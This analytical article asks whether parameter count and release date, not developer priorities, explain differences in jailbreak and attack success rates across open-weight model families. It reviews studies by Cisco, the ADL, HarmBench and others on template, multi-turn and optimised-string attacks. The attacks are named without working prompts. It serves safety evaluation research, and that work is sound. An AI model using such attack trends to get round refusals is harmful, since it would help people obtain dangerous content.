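# Model size and release date as confounders in safety comparisons of open-weight model families

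## What safety comparisons between model families measure

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi and the models of Mistral and DeepSeek are among the best known. Each name covers a family, which is all the models one developer releases under that name. Families come in numbered generations (Qwen2.5, then Qwen3), and developers often release a generation in several sizes. The usual measure of size is the parameter count, the number of trained values in the model. "1B" in a model's name means one billion parameters.

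Developers first pretrain these models on a very large body of writing to predict text, then post-train them to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. These refusals matter more when people run an open-weight model on their own computers, because the model then lacks the filters and monitoring that a company can put around a chatbot on its own servers.

Safety testers measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. They send it a set of such requests and calculate the share it carries out, called the harmful compliance rate. A direct request states the harmful demand plainly. When testers disguise or optimise their requests to avoid refusal, they usually report the same share as an attack success rate. Few testers label thousands of replies themselves. Most use a judge, a program (usually another language model) that marks each reply as compliant or not.

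Safety comparisons often rank models from different developers. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), for instance, reports large differences in behavior among variants of Phi, Mistral, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.2, Qwen and Gemma. Two rankings from late 2025, one by Cisco and one by the Anti-Defamation League, put Google's Gemma 3 at opposite ends. This makes them a good test of whether such rankings measure how much each developer cares about safety, as readers easily assume.

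### Cisco's ranking of eight models

Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models for the networking company Cisco, one from each of eight developers. In the single-turn test, they sent every model the same 1,024 prompts, drawn at random from a private database, with no follow-up. An attack counted as successful if the reply broke the model's safeguards, for example by revealing a hidden system prompt or producing harmful content.

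In the multi-turn test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a fairly old model, both ran the attacks and judged the results. It pursued 96 malicious aims using five kinds of strategy, including gradual escalation and role-play, and adapted its messages to the replies it received. Conversations averaged five to ten turns. Chang and colleagues report a total of 499 conversations "across all models", but 96 aims times five strategies already makes 480, so the figure more likely applies to each model.

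| Model | Developer | Total parameters (billions) | Release | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | 123 | July 2024 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 70.81 |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta | 70 | December 2024 | 16.70% | 87.02% | 70.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 32 | April 2025 | 12.70% | 86.18% | 73.48 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | about 671 | August 2025 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 61.58 |
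| Phi-4 | Microsoft | about 14 | December 2024 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 47.85 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | about 106 | July 2025 | 7.42% | 48.36% | 40.94 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | OpenAI | 20 | August 2025 | 6.35% | 39.66% | 33.32 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | Google | 1 | March 2025 | 15.33% | 25.86% | 10.53 |

The last three columns come from Chang and colleagues, and the sizes and dates come from other sources. Four of the sizes appear in the models' names, and Willison's *Mistral Large 2*, a note on that model's release, gives its size as 123 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Jul 2024)* dates the model to July 24, 2024, and the licence on Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024) is dated December 6, 2024. The remaining sizes and months are commonly quoted approximate figures, but the calculations below use only the order of the models.

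The order in the multi-turn column is fairly reliable at the extremes, since Mistral Large-2 had the highest attack success rate under all five strategies and Gemma-3-1B-IT the lowest. The order of models with similar rates is less certain. With about 500 conversations per model, sampling error near the top of the table is roughly three points either way, and less than one point separates Llama from Qwen.

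Chang and colleagues attribute the order to the developers' aims. They write in the abstract that "alignment strategies and lab priorities significantly influence resilience", but say more cautiously in the body that such things "may factor into" it. Their evidence is the developers' documents. Meta tells users that they are in control of safety, Mistral acknowledges that its model has no moderation mechanisms, and Google describes rigorous safety protocols for Gemma. According to Chang and colleagues, the technical reports from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not acknowledge safety or security at all.

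Google's document is evidence for this explanation and predates the test, but it describes a whole generation of models, and Chang and colleagues tested one very small member of it. If Google's priorities explain the 25.86%, a Gemma 3 model many times larger should do about as well, but they did not test one. The single-turn results also fit their account poorly, because Gemma-3-1B-IT has the fourth-highest attack success rate of the eight models, above Qwen, GLM, Phi-4 and GPT-OSS. They acknowledge that a small gap between the two tests can go with a weaker defence against single messages.

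Cisco has a commercial interest in finding high attack success rates for all the models. The testing tool is part of AI Defense, a product Cisco sells, and the company's post announcing the study urges organisations to adopt AI security solutions. Cisco has less obvious reason to favour Google over Mistral, so this interest casts more doubt on the level of the rates than on their order. The bigger problem for outsiders is probably that the prompt database is private, so they cannot rerun the test.

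### Size and date in the same table

If a safety comparison table includes only one model per developer, any two models in it differ in developer, parameter count and release date at once. Readers can't tell from the table alone how much each factor contributes to the difference in the models' safety scores.

A confounder is a factor that differs between the families compared and also changes the harmful compliance rate. The wording of Cisco's 1,024 prompts affects the rate, but it is not a confounder because every model received the same prompts. Licence terms differ between models but presumably don't affect how a model replies, so they aren't confounders either. Parameter count differs by a factor of several hundred between Gemma-3-1B-IT and DeepSeek v3.1, so it is a large confounder if it also changes the rate.

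Differences in model size can be mistaken for differences in how developers approach safety. Suppose two developers use the same post-training, and attack success rises with model size from 25% at 1 billion parameters to 85% at 70 billion, regardless of developer. A tester who compares the first developer's 1B model with the second developer's 70B model will find a gap of 60 percentage points and may well conclude that the first developer takes safety more seriously. Swapping the sizes would reverse the conclusion.

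Spearman's rank correlation gives a rough idea of whether something like this could be going on in Cisco's table. It compares two orderings of the same items and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to +1 (identical). With n models, and d the difference between a model's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Ranking the eight models by total parameters and by multi-turn attack success gives Σd² = 32, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − (6 × 32)/504, or about +0.62, meaning attacks tended to succeed more often against larger models. More than half of the 32 comes from DeepSeek v3.1, which is the largest model but only fourth in attack success, and GLM-4.5-Air, which is third largest but sixth in attack success. For release date, Σd² = 128 and ρ is about −0.52, so attacks tended to succeed less often against newer models. Two pairs of models share a release month, and the ranking places Llama 3.3 just before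 Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20b just before DeepSeek v3.1.

Neither correlation differs reliably from zero. If the two orderings were unrelated, eight models would still produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.62, in either direction, about one time in nine, and one at least as strong as 0.52 about one time in five. Either size or date could still have produced part of the ranking. With only eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so a fairly strong effect could go undetected.

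The correlation for size also depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. DeepSeek v3.1, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-OSS-20b are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token (the short piece of text that a model reads or writes at one step). Commonly quoted active counts are about 37 billion for DeepSeek v3.1, 12 billion for GLM-4.5-Air and a little under 4 billion for GPT-OSS-20b. For the other five models, active and total parameters are the same. Ranking by active parameters lowers Σd² to 2 and raises ρ to about +0.98. The order by size then matches Cisco's order except that DeepSeek and Qwen are swapped. Unrelated orderings would match this closely about once in 2,500 tries.

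There are good reasons not to rely on this striking correlation. Total and active parameters are both defensible measures of size, and it is easy to prefer whichever fits better after seeing the results. Each developer also appears only once, so we can't separate the effect of size from that of the developer. Perhaps the companies that put more work into refusals also happened to be the ones whose smaller models Cisco chose. Size also overlaps with release date, because the newer models in this set tend to have fewer active parameters (ρ is about −0.45). Still, ranking the models by active parameter count alone gives almost the same order as Cisco's results, so size explains them as well as developers' priorities do.

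Reasoning mode, a setting or version in which a model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, is another possible confounder. Qwen3, DeepSeek v3.1, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-OSS can work this way, while the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi models in the table do not. Chang and colleagues do not report which setting they used.

They do recognize that their design does not account for model size, and one of their proposals for further research is to compare several sizes from one family, such as Llama 3 at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They say larger models might be safer because of "richer contextual understanding", or easier to exploit because of their greater capacity.

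### The Anti-Defamation League's ranking

In December 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published a ranking of models in *The Safety Divide*. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest of the open-weight models, with 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3 scored lowest, with 57. Cisco's multi-turn attacks, by contrast, had succeeded against Phi-4 about twice as often as against Gemma-3-1B-IT.

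ADL tested 17 open-weight models with ten prompts, covering antisemitic tropes, Holocaust denial, explosives and illegal firearms among other things. It sent each prompt to each model ten times, which makes 100 replies per model and 1,700 in all. A program then scanned the replies for set phrases and words and calculated three rates for each model: R, how often it refused; E, how often it used what ADL calls evasion, such as answering "for educational purposes only"; and H, how often the reply contained words from a list of harmful terms. The guardrail score combines them:

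score = W_R × R + W_E × (1 − E) + (1 − W_R − W_E) × (1 − H).

The weights W_R and W_E vary by prompt, so that refusing counts for more when the request is plainly dangerous. The resulting score differs from an attack success rate. A model that refuses everything scores close to the maximum. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused nearly every prompt and scored 0.99, and ADL left it out of most of the results as an outlier. ADL also warns that keyword matching can miss the context of a reply, and describes the study as exploratory.

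ADL scores a model on its reply to one message, so its results are more fairly compared with Cisco's single-turn results, and this removes some of the disagreement between the two. Phi-4 had a lower single-turn attack success rate (6.35%) than Gemma-3-1B-IT (15.33%), and ADL ranked the two models in the same order. The Llama results are harder to reconcile. Of the open-weight models ADL ranked, Llama-3.1 produced the least harmful content (5%). ADL also found no evasion in Llama-3.3, but Llama 3.3 had the third-highest single-turn attack success rate in Cisco's test.

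ADL's discussion of its results gives sizes for several models (DeepSeek-R1 at 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5 at 14 billion, Phi-3 at both 3.8 and 14 billion, and gpt-oss at 20 billion) but not for Gemma-3 and Phi-4, which are at opposite ends of the ranking. "Phi-4" usually means the model with about 14 billion parameters, but Google released Gemma 3 in sizes from 1 billion to 27 billion. ADL's score of 57 for "Gemma-3" and Cisco's result for the 1B model therefore can't be assumed to describe the same model. Size does not seem to have guided ADL's choice of models. In Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025), Daniel Kelley of ADL says his team chose models by popularity, recency and availability, and included older ones mostly to follow one family through its versions.

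ADL followed the Phi family. On the prompt ADL uses as its example, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 gave nonsensical and off-topic answers. The 14-billion Phi-3 answered more sensibly but repeated stereotypes from the prompt, and Phi-4 mixed refusals with suggestions for more ethical content. ADL describes this as "iterative alignment refinement over time" but does not claim a steady improvement. However, only the change from Phi-3 to Phi-4 is a change over time, because the two Phi-3 models belong to the same generation and differ in size. Their replies differed mainly in whether the model could produce a relevant answer at all, a problem that also affects how judges score very small models. These are a few example replies from one family, so they don't establish how large either effect is, but they do show replies changing with both size and generation while the developer stays the same.

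Scores also vary widely among OpenAI's models. ADL ran two of the company's closed models for comparison, and GPT-4o scored 0.94 while the newer GPT-5 scored 0.75. With gpt-oss-20b at 0.99, the spread within one developer is 24 points, nearly as wide as the 27 points between Phi-4 and Gemma-3. GPT-5's lower score also runs against the trend in Cisco's table. ADL suggests that this may partly reflect a design choice, since OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial or high-level answers where GPT-4o would have refused. A measure that rewards refusal gives such answers lower scores whether or not they are dangerous.

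Knowing only who developed a model gives little indication of its safety score. There may still be a family effect, meaning a difference between families that remains after controlling for size, release date and reasoning mode, and the developers' documents give some reason to expect one. Detecting it requires several models per family, chosen so that the families overlap in size and release date. Adjusting for release date also requires care, because part of the change over time is the developer's own progress on safety.

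## How parameter count affects harmful compliance

Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded more often against models with more active parameters. Other testers have found that larger models are harder to attack, and some have found no relationship between size and attack success. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kinds of attack they used and the range of model sizes they tested.

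A larger parameter count can lower the harmful compliance rate because larger models learn to refuse more reliably. Small models more often fail to treat a request as harmful, so direct requests work on them more often. They are also more vulnerable to fixed templates, which are stock passages, such as a role-play set-up, that a tester wraps around any request.

Larger models can also have higher rates of harmful compliance because they follow complicated requests better. Some attacks bury the harmful request in a long scenario or approach it gradually over several messages. A larger model may follow the whole exchange and comply, while a very small model may lose track of the request and give an irrelevant reply, which the judge records as a failed attack.

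### Families from 7B to 70B

The best-known early result on size comes from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which tested 33 models with 18 attack methods on 510 harmful behaviours. Across six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the researchers found no correlation between size and attack success within families, contrary to earlier work suggesting that larger models would be harder to attack. For example, attacks that optimise a string of text against the model succeeded on average 31.8% of the time against the 7B version of Llama 2 and 30.2% against the 13B version. Differences between families were much larger, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training data and procedures matter far more than size.

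Copyright requests were the exception, since the largest models complied with them more often. HarmBench counts a copyright attack as successful only if the reply contains the protected text, and the smaller models probably couldn't reproduce it. For all other requests an attempt is enough, so code that doesn't work still counts if it was clearly meant to do what the user asked for.

Counting attempts to comply with harmful requests, even failed ones, keeps a model from looking safe merely because it is incompetent. But a model that misunderstands a disguised request won't attempt it at all, so this scoring can still favour models with poor comprehension. That probably mattered little in HarmBench, where the smallest models in the size comparison had 7 billion parameters. It matters more for the much smaller models that people now run on phones and laptops.

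### Simple attacks on small models

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested ten open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters and two closed Gemini models, whose sizes Google does not publish. Each model received 400 direct requests and then the same requests inside published templates.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Direct requests | Template attacks |
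|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 16.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | 4.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 1.8% | 12.0% |

Template attacks succeeded less often on larger models, both within the Qwen and Llama families and across the table as a whole. The Spearman correlation between total parameters and template success is about −0.96 for these ten models. In Cisco's multi-turn results, the correlation with active parameters was about as strong, but positive.

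Factors other than size may explain part of the fall. Pal ran the models below 8B on a free cloud GPU, compressed to four bits per parameter, and sent the prompts for the larger models to hosting companies. Those companies may add their own filters, and they use their own settings for how randomly a model picks its words. The Llama models also come from two generations, 3.2 for the small ones and 3.1 for the 70B.

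Two of the comparisons avoid both problems. Template success fell by about 12 points from Llama 3.2 1B to 3B and by almost 20 points from Qwen2.5 0.5B to 7B. Both drops are larger than sampling error would easily produce with 400 prompts. The largest drop, 39 points from Qwen2.5 7B to 72B, coincides with the change from local to hosted models. HarmBench found no effect of size over about the same range. Pal suggests that the two studies disagree partly because most of HarmBench's models were larger than Pal's small ones, but that can't explain a steep drop above 7B.

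Templates raised the rate by 59.0 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and by only 10.8 points for the largest, which makes them look far more damaging to small models. Pal prefers to compare odds. The odds of a rate p are p/(1 − p), and the effect of the templates is the change in the logarithm of the odds,

s = ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)),

where p₁ is the rate for direct requests and p₂ the rate for the same requests inside templates. For the 0.5B model, s is 0.89 − (−2.01) = 2.90, so the templates multiplied the odds of compliance by about 18. For the 72B model, s is −1.94 − (−4.00) = 2.06, and they multiplied the odds by about 8. All twelve models fall between 1.7 and 2.9, and after a correction for plausible judge errors the average difference between small and large models almost disappears. Templates seem to weaken refusals by a broadly similar factor at every size. Small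 models do worse mainly because they already comply with more direct requests.

Small models may comply with direct harmful requests more often because they learn less from the same safety training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2025) examines adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and then train it on the attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to become equally robust, although each example took more computation. Most of the experiments used text classifiers, such as spam filters, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals.

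Howe and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5 chat models, which Alibaba had trained to refuse, at sizes from 0.5B to 14B. The 0.5B model refused about 56% of harmful prompts before any attack, and the 14B model refused about 98%. An attack that adds an optimised string to the prompt succeeded less often at each larger size, even though they counted only the prompts that a model had refused at first. Among classifiers without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On the spam task, attacks succeeded more often against a 6.7B model than against one with 124 million parameters. Size seems to help mostly by making safety training more effective, so it should help less when a developer does little safety training.

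Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, found a large effect of size in Stability AI's StableLM family. StableLM 2 at 1.6B complied with 75.7% of direct harmful requests, compared with 18.6% for the 12B version. A second 1.6B model with different post-training complied with 61.4%, so post-training accounts for some of the variation, but both small models complied far more often than the 12B one.

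### Attacks that depend on comprehension

The StableLM models were part of a much larger test. Wang and colleagues collected 59 models from 15 families, all between 135 million and 5 billion parameters, and added the 12B StableLM and a 14B Qwen3 for comparison. They put 70 harmful questions to each model using twelve methods, one of which was to ask directly. A HarmBench judge labelled the replies.

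Among the 59 small models, size had almost no correlation with the average success rate over the twelve methods (ρ = +0.11, well within the range expected by chance). However, success clearly rose with size for two methods, one that automatically rewrites long human-written templates (ρ = +0.44) and one that adds an optimised string to an elaborate template (ρ = +0.50). Both use long, fairly intricate prompts, which larger models are better able to follow.

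The average across attacks hides the effect of size because harmful compliance rises with size under some attacks and falls under others. The results for the four Qwen3 models, all from one generation, show how much these effects can differ.

| Kind of attack | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 35.7% | 24.3% | 22.9% | 20.0% |
| Fixed human-written templates | 17.4% | 36.0% | 26.6% | 21.1% |
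| Automatically rewritten templates | 48.6% | 70.0% | 48.6% | 10.0% |
| Elaborate template with optimised string | 41.4% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 95.7% |
| Gradual escalation over several messages | 30.0% | 38.6% | 38.6% | 45.7% |
| Average of all twelve methods | 45.2% | 50.4% | 40.5% | 40.6% |

With 70 questions, many of these rates could be off by about ten points. The fall for direct requests and the rise for gradual escalation are each about 16 points across the size range, barely more than chance could produce. The rise from 41.4% to 95.7% is far too large to be chance, as is the drop to 10.0% for automatically rewritten templates at 14B. That drop conflicts with the idea that better comprehension always makes a model more vulnerable to long prompts. The 14B model may have learned to recognise that kind of template.

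Replies from the weakest models support the explanation based on comprehension. MobiLlama-0.5B complied with 52.9% of direct requests but only 1.4% when the user built up to the request over several messages. A model that readily answers harmful questions is unlikely to have good defences against longer attacks. Wang and colleagues also scored how relevant each reply was to the harmful goal. The families that did best against complicated attacks gave the least relevant replies to them, so their apparent safety came mostly from failing to understand the attacks.

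Microsoft released Phi-3-mini in two versions with the same parameter count, one able to read about 4,000 tokens at once and the other about 128,000. On the three longest kinds of attack, success rates were 12 to 16 points higher against the 128,000-token version. Small models usually have tighter limits on how much they can read at once.

Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, predicted the results better than parameter count did. Models with higher scores complied with fewer direct harmful requests (ρ = −0.71) but were more vulnerable to gradual escalation (ρ = +0.54). Parameter count is only a rough guide to what a model can understand, since a developer can make a small model more capable by training it on more or better text. The comparison is also observational, and models of the same size differ in many ways besides data, including whether they had preference training, which tended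 to raise attack success.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that attack success generally rises with size among DeepSeek's distilled models. DeepSeek made these by training other developers' smaller models on reasoning written by its own large model, R1.

The models at different sizes therefore do not all share a starting point. Wang and colleagues state that DeepSeek built the 1.5B and 7B distilled Qwen models they discuss on Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics. Wu and colleagues label their models only by size, but DeepSeek released distilled models at all five of those sizes, and at 70B, in January 2025. If these are the models they tested, the 8B model started from Meta's Llama 3.1, and the 14B and 32B models from general versions of Qwen2.5.

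| Size | Probable base model | Direct request | Human-written templates | Optimised string | Attack on the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math | 34.4% | 30.7% | 33.4% | 35.5% |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math | 40.9% | 39.1% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| 8B | Llama 3.1 | 41.6% | 41.6% | 44.7% | 43.8% |
| 14B | Qwen2.5 | 41.6% | 41.2% | 35.9% | 46.0% |
| 32B | Qwen2.5 | 40.0% | 41.2% | 55.3% | 51.7% |

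Compliance with direct requests and human-written templates rose only between 1.5B and 7B. Above 7B the rates hardly changed, much as HarmBench found for other families. The two more elaborate attacks continued to succeed more often as size increased, although the optimised string did worse at 14B than at 7B or 8B. The most reliable comparisons are between models with the same base. Among these, all four rates rose from 1.5B to 7B, but only those for the two elaborate attacks rose from 14B to 32B.

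Wu and colleagues' tables list the same five success rates under two different attacks. At least one of those columns is probably a copying error, so the figures above exclude both.

The rise under the optimised string contrasts with the results of Howe and colleagues, who used the same kind of attack on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models and found that larger ones were safer. Differences in refusal training could explain the contrast. Alibaba's chat models had gone through safety training, whereas Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled models often began to reason about a harmful question without recognising the intent behind it. They attribute this to a lack of safety examples in the distillation data. Without refusal training, a larger model would understand more but gain few extra defences.

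In the same paper, Wang and colleagues tested that explanation more directly by comparing models of the same size. They ran two other 1.5B models that researchers had distilled from the same family of reasoning models, with explicit safety reasoning in the data. Average attack success was 6.7% for one and 1.6% for the other, against 28.9% for DeepSeek's own 1.5B model. Training data made a difference of more than 20 points with no change in parameter count. The safety data could also have made the models refuse harmless requests more often, which attack success rates don't measure.

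### Total and active parameters

Two models in Pal's table are mixture-of-experts models, so their total and active parameters differ. Each layer of Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B contains eight blocks called experts, and a small router selects two of them for each token. The model has about 47 billion parameters in total, but only about 13 billion are active for any one token. The total is less than eight times seven billion because the experts share the rest of the model.

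Pal's template attacks succeeded against Mixtral 41.0% of the time, compared with 17.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters in total but uses about 13 billion to process each token. Its result looks poor for a 47-billion-parameter model but ordinary for a 13-billion-parameter one, because the rate falls between those of Qwen2.5 at 7B and at 72B.

Active parameter count predicts DeepSeek-V3's result less well. The model has 671 billion total parameters, with active parameters usually estimated at about 37 billion. Based on its active parameters, it should do somewhat worse than the 70B models, but its template success rate of 12.0% is the lowest of any open-weight model Pal tested. Ranking the ten open-weight models by active instead of total parameters changes the correlation with template success only slightly, from −0.96 to about −0.93. The same switch made a much larger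 difference to Cisco's multi-turn results.

There are arguments for measuring a mixture-of-experts model by either its total or its active parameters. All the parameters can store what the model learned in training, including when to refuse, while the active ones determine how much computation goes into each token. The router complicates the choice because refusals may depend heavily on a few experts. Pal cites an experiment on a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model in which switching off 12 experts cut refusals by 22%. Mixtral is also the oldest model in Pal's set, so its age could explain its high rate as well as its size could. Reporting both counts lets readers see whether a trend depends on which count is used.

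### Fixed attackers and larger targets

Pal's templates are the same for every model, but many tests use a second language model to write the attacks, as Cisco's multi-turn test did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A fixed attacker is harder for a weak target to resist than for a strong one. The attacker has to disguise the harmful request, and a target that is better than the attacker at inferring people's intentions has a good chance of detecting the disguise.

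Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured this on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They first removed the attackers' own refusals, so that a well-behaved attacker would not look like a weak one. They then measured each model's general capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and for each target fitted a curve of the form

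logit(attack success) = α + β × (attacker's capability − target's capability),

with capability scores on the same log-odds scale. The coefficient β describes how quickly success falls as the target pulls ahead, and α leaves room for targets that are safer or less safe than their capability suggests. Across the targets, success declined gradually as a target's score approached that of the strongest attacker and dropped rapidly once the target was ahead.

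Four models, Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B and Llama 3 at 8B, resisted attacks much better than their capability predicted, but later Llama models did not keep that advantage. Panfilov and colleagues take the four models' resistance as a sign that heavy safety training can protect a model against attackers stronger than itself. The later decline also means that safety can vary between generations of the same developer's models.

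In *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, Nathanson, Matuszek and Williams (2026) ran about 6,000 conversations between attacker and target models of 0.6B to 120B parameters. Three judge models scored the harmfulness of each result from 1 to 5. Average harm rose with the logarithm of the attacker-to-target size ratio (correlation 0.51), which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The paper describes this result as correlational because larger models also differ from smaller ones in data and safety training.

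The size ratio combines two quantities, since log(attacker/target) = log(attacker) − log(target). Harm could correlate with the ratio only because larger attackers are better at attacking, even if the target's size made no difference. Average harm did vary almost twice as much between attackers as between targets (variances of 0.180 and 0.097). Nathanson and colleagues also did not remove the attackers' tendency to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B refused to attack 59% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B only 0.3%. The study dropped the conversations in which the attacker refused, but the models that refused often may also have attacked less effectively in the rest. It is therefore weaker evidence than Panfilov and colleagues' study that larger targets are safer.

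Cisco's test used GPT-3.5 Turbo to attack every model. It is almost certainly more capable than Gemma-3-1B-IT and less capable than DeepSeek v3.1 or Llama 3.3, which should have made the larger models harder to attack. Yet its attacks succeeded far more often against them, so whatever made the larger models more vulnerable must have outweighed that advantage.

One likely reason for the conflict is that Panfilov and colleagues used the highest success rate that any attacker and method achieved against each target, with up to 25 attempts per request. Under that rule, a small model that loses track of long conversations still counts as vulnerable if a simple one-message attack works on it. Cisco reported multi-turn attacks separately, so a small model's confusion could lower the success rate of those attacks. Panfilov and colleagues also gave every target the same safety instructions, taken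 from Llama 2, which would reduce differences in how the models behave by default.

### Reconciling the results

The evidence mostly suggests that larger models respond more safely to direct harmful requests, at least where developers have trained them to refuse. StableLM, Qwen3 and the Qwen2.5 chat models all became safer with size. DeepSeek's distilled models, which had little safety training, did not.

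For attacks that need a model to follow a long prompt, harmful compliance rises most clearly with size among very small models. Attacks with rewritten templates never succeeded against Hugging Face's SmolLM2 at 135 million parameters, but succeeded 34.3% of the time at 360 million and 61.4% at 1.7 billion. The rise was sharper for Gemma 3, from 0% at 270 million parameters to 87.1% at 1 billion. Beyond a few billion parameters, most models can probably understand such prompts, and further growth does not necessarily make them more vulnerable.

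Two studies that tried fixed templates on the same small models disagree about the effect of size. In Pal's test, the templates succeeded against Llama 3.2 65.6% of the time at 1B and 53.8% at 3B. Wang and colleagues found much lower rates that rose with size, from 7.4% to 16.9%. The studies used different templates and judges, and they also generated text differently. Wang and colleagues always had a model choose its most likely next token, while Pal let most models choose with some randomness. For Phi-3.5-mini, the only local model for which Pal also used the most likely token, the two studies found nearly the same success rate, at 25.4% and 28.0%. That one match could be a coincidence, and randomness seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 7.4% and 65.6%. Until someone reruns both sets of templates under the same conditions, it isn't safe to assume that small models are always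 more vulnerable to them.

Above 7 billion parameters, the results depend heavily on the family. *JailBound* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often against the 14B Qwen2.5, the 9B Qwen3.5 and the 12B Gemma than against the smaller and larger members of each series. This mid-size peak could arise if comprehension improves early and refusals become reliable only at larger sizes. But DeepSeek's 14B model was less vulnerable to an optimised string than the next smaller and next larger DeepSeek models, and HarmBench found no consistent trend. Between families, size can matter very little. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attacks succeeded against Mistral 7B 62.0% of the time and against Llama 3.1 8B only 18.4% of the time.

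Peaks and dips at a single size may also be partly luck. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares 150 models, all with 1 billion parameters and the same safety training. The models came from 25 mixtures of pretraining data. Each mixture had three pretraining runs with different random starting points and data orders, and each pretrained model had two post-training runs. The choice of data explained about 49% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. The rest came from chance differences in training, with 32% from the pretraining run and 19% from the order of examples in post-training. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the data, and they don't measure how many percentage points separated the models. Most studies of size test just one model at each size, so they can't separate this kind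 of luck from an effect of size.

A tester therefore can't correct for size with a single adjustment. The same gap in parameter count can make a 1B model look worse than a 70B model on direct requests and better in a long conversation, even if their developers trained them with equal care. For example, Cisco's researchers linked Gemma-3-1B-IT's low multi-turn attack success rate (25.86%) to Google's safety priorities. But when Wang and colleagues escalated gradually over several messages, one of the strategies Cisco also used, they succeeded against the same model 44.3% of the time. Their rates for Llama 3.2 at 1B (47.1%) and Qwen2.5 at 0.5B (42.9%) were similar, so Gemma was not unusually safe among models of about its size.

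## How release date affects harmful compliance

Unlike parameter count, release date matters only indirectly, because it roughly determines which post-training methods the developer could use, which attacks researchers had already published and which benchmark prompts were already on the internet. Models of a given size have also become more capable over the years, so a newer 2B model usually follows long instructions better than an older one.

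Across many developers, newer models tend to look safer. In Cisco's table, attack success fell with release date (ρ of about −0.52). *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found a similar correlation of −0.46 among the open-weight ones. *JailMeter* (2026) ran 11 published attack methods against four Llama and eight GPT models, and success declined for newer models, most clearly within a family. None of these trends shows which of the changes over time was responsible.

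### Post-training methods by period

Supervised fine-tuning is the oldest and simplest method. The developer collects example conversations, including refusals of harmful requests, and trains the model to reproduce the replies. How well the model refuses depends on how many refusals the examples contain and how varied the harmful requests are.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually comes after supervised fine-tuning. People compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which reply people would prefer. The developer then adjusts the chat model so that its replies score higher on the reward model. Meta used this method for Llama 2 in July 2023, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

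Direct preference optimisation, published in May 2023, learns from the same kind of comparison but needs no reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂, training minimises

−ln σ( β [ ln(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − ln(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)) ] ),

where π is the probability the model now gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β sets how firmly training holds the model near its starting point. The loss falls as preferred replies become more likely relative to rejected ones. The method is cheap and fairly simple to run, which made it attractive to small developers.

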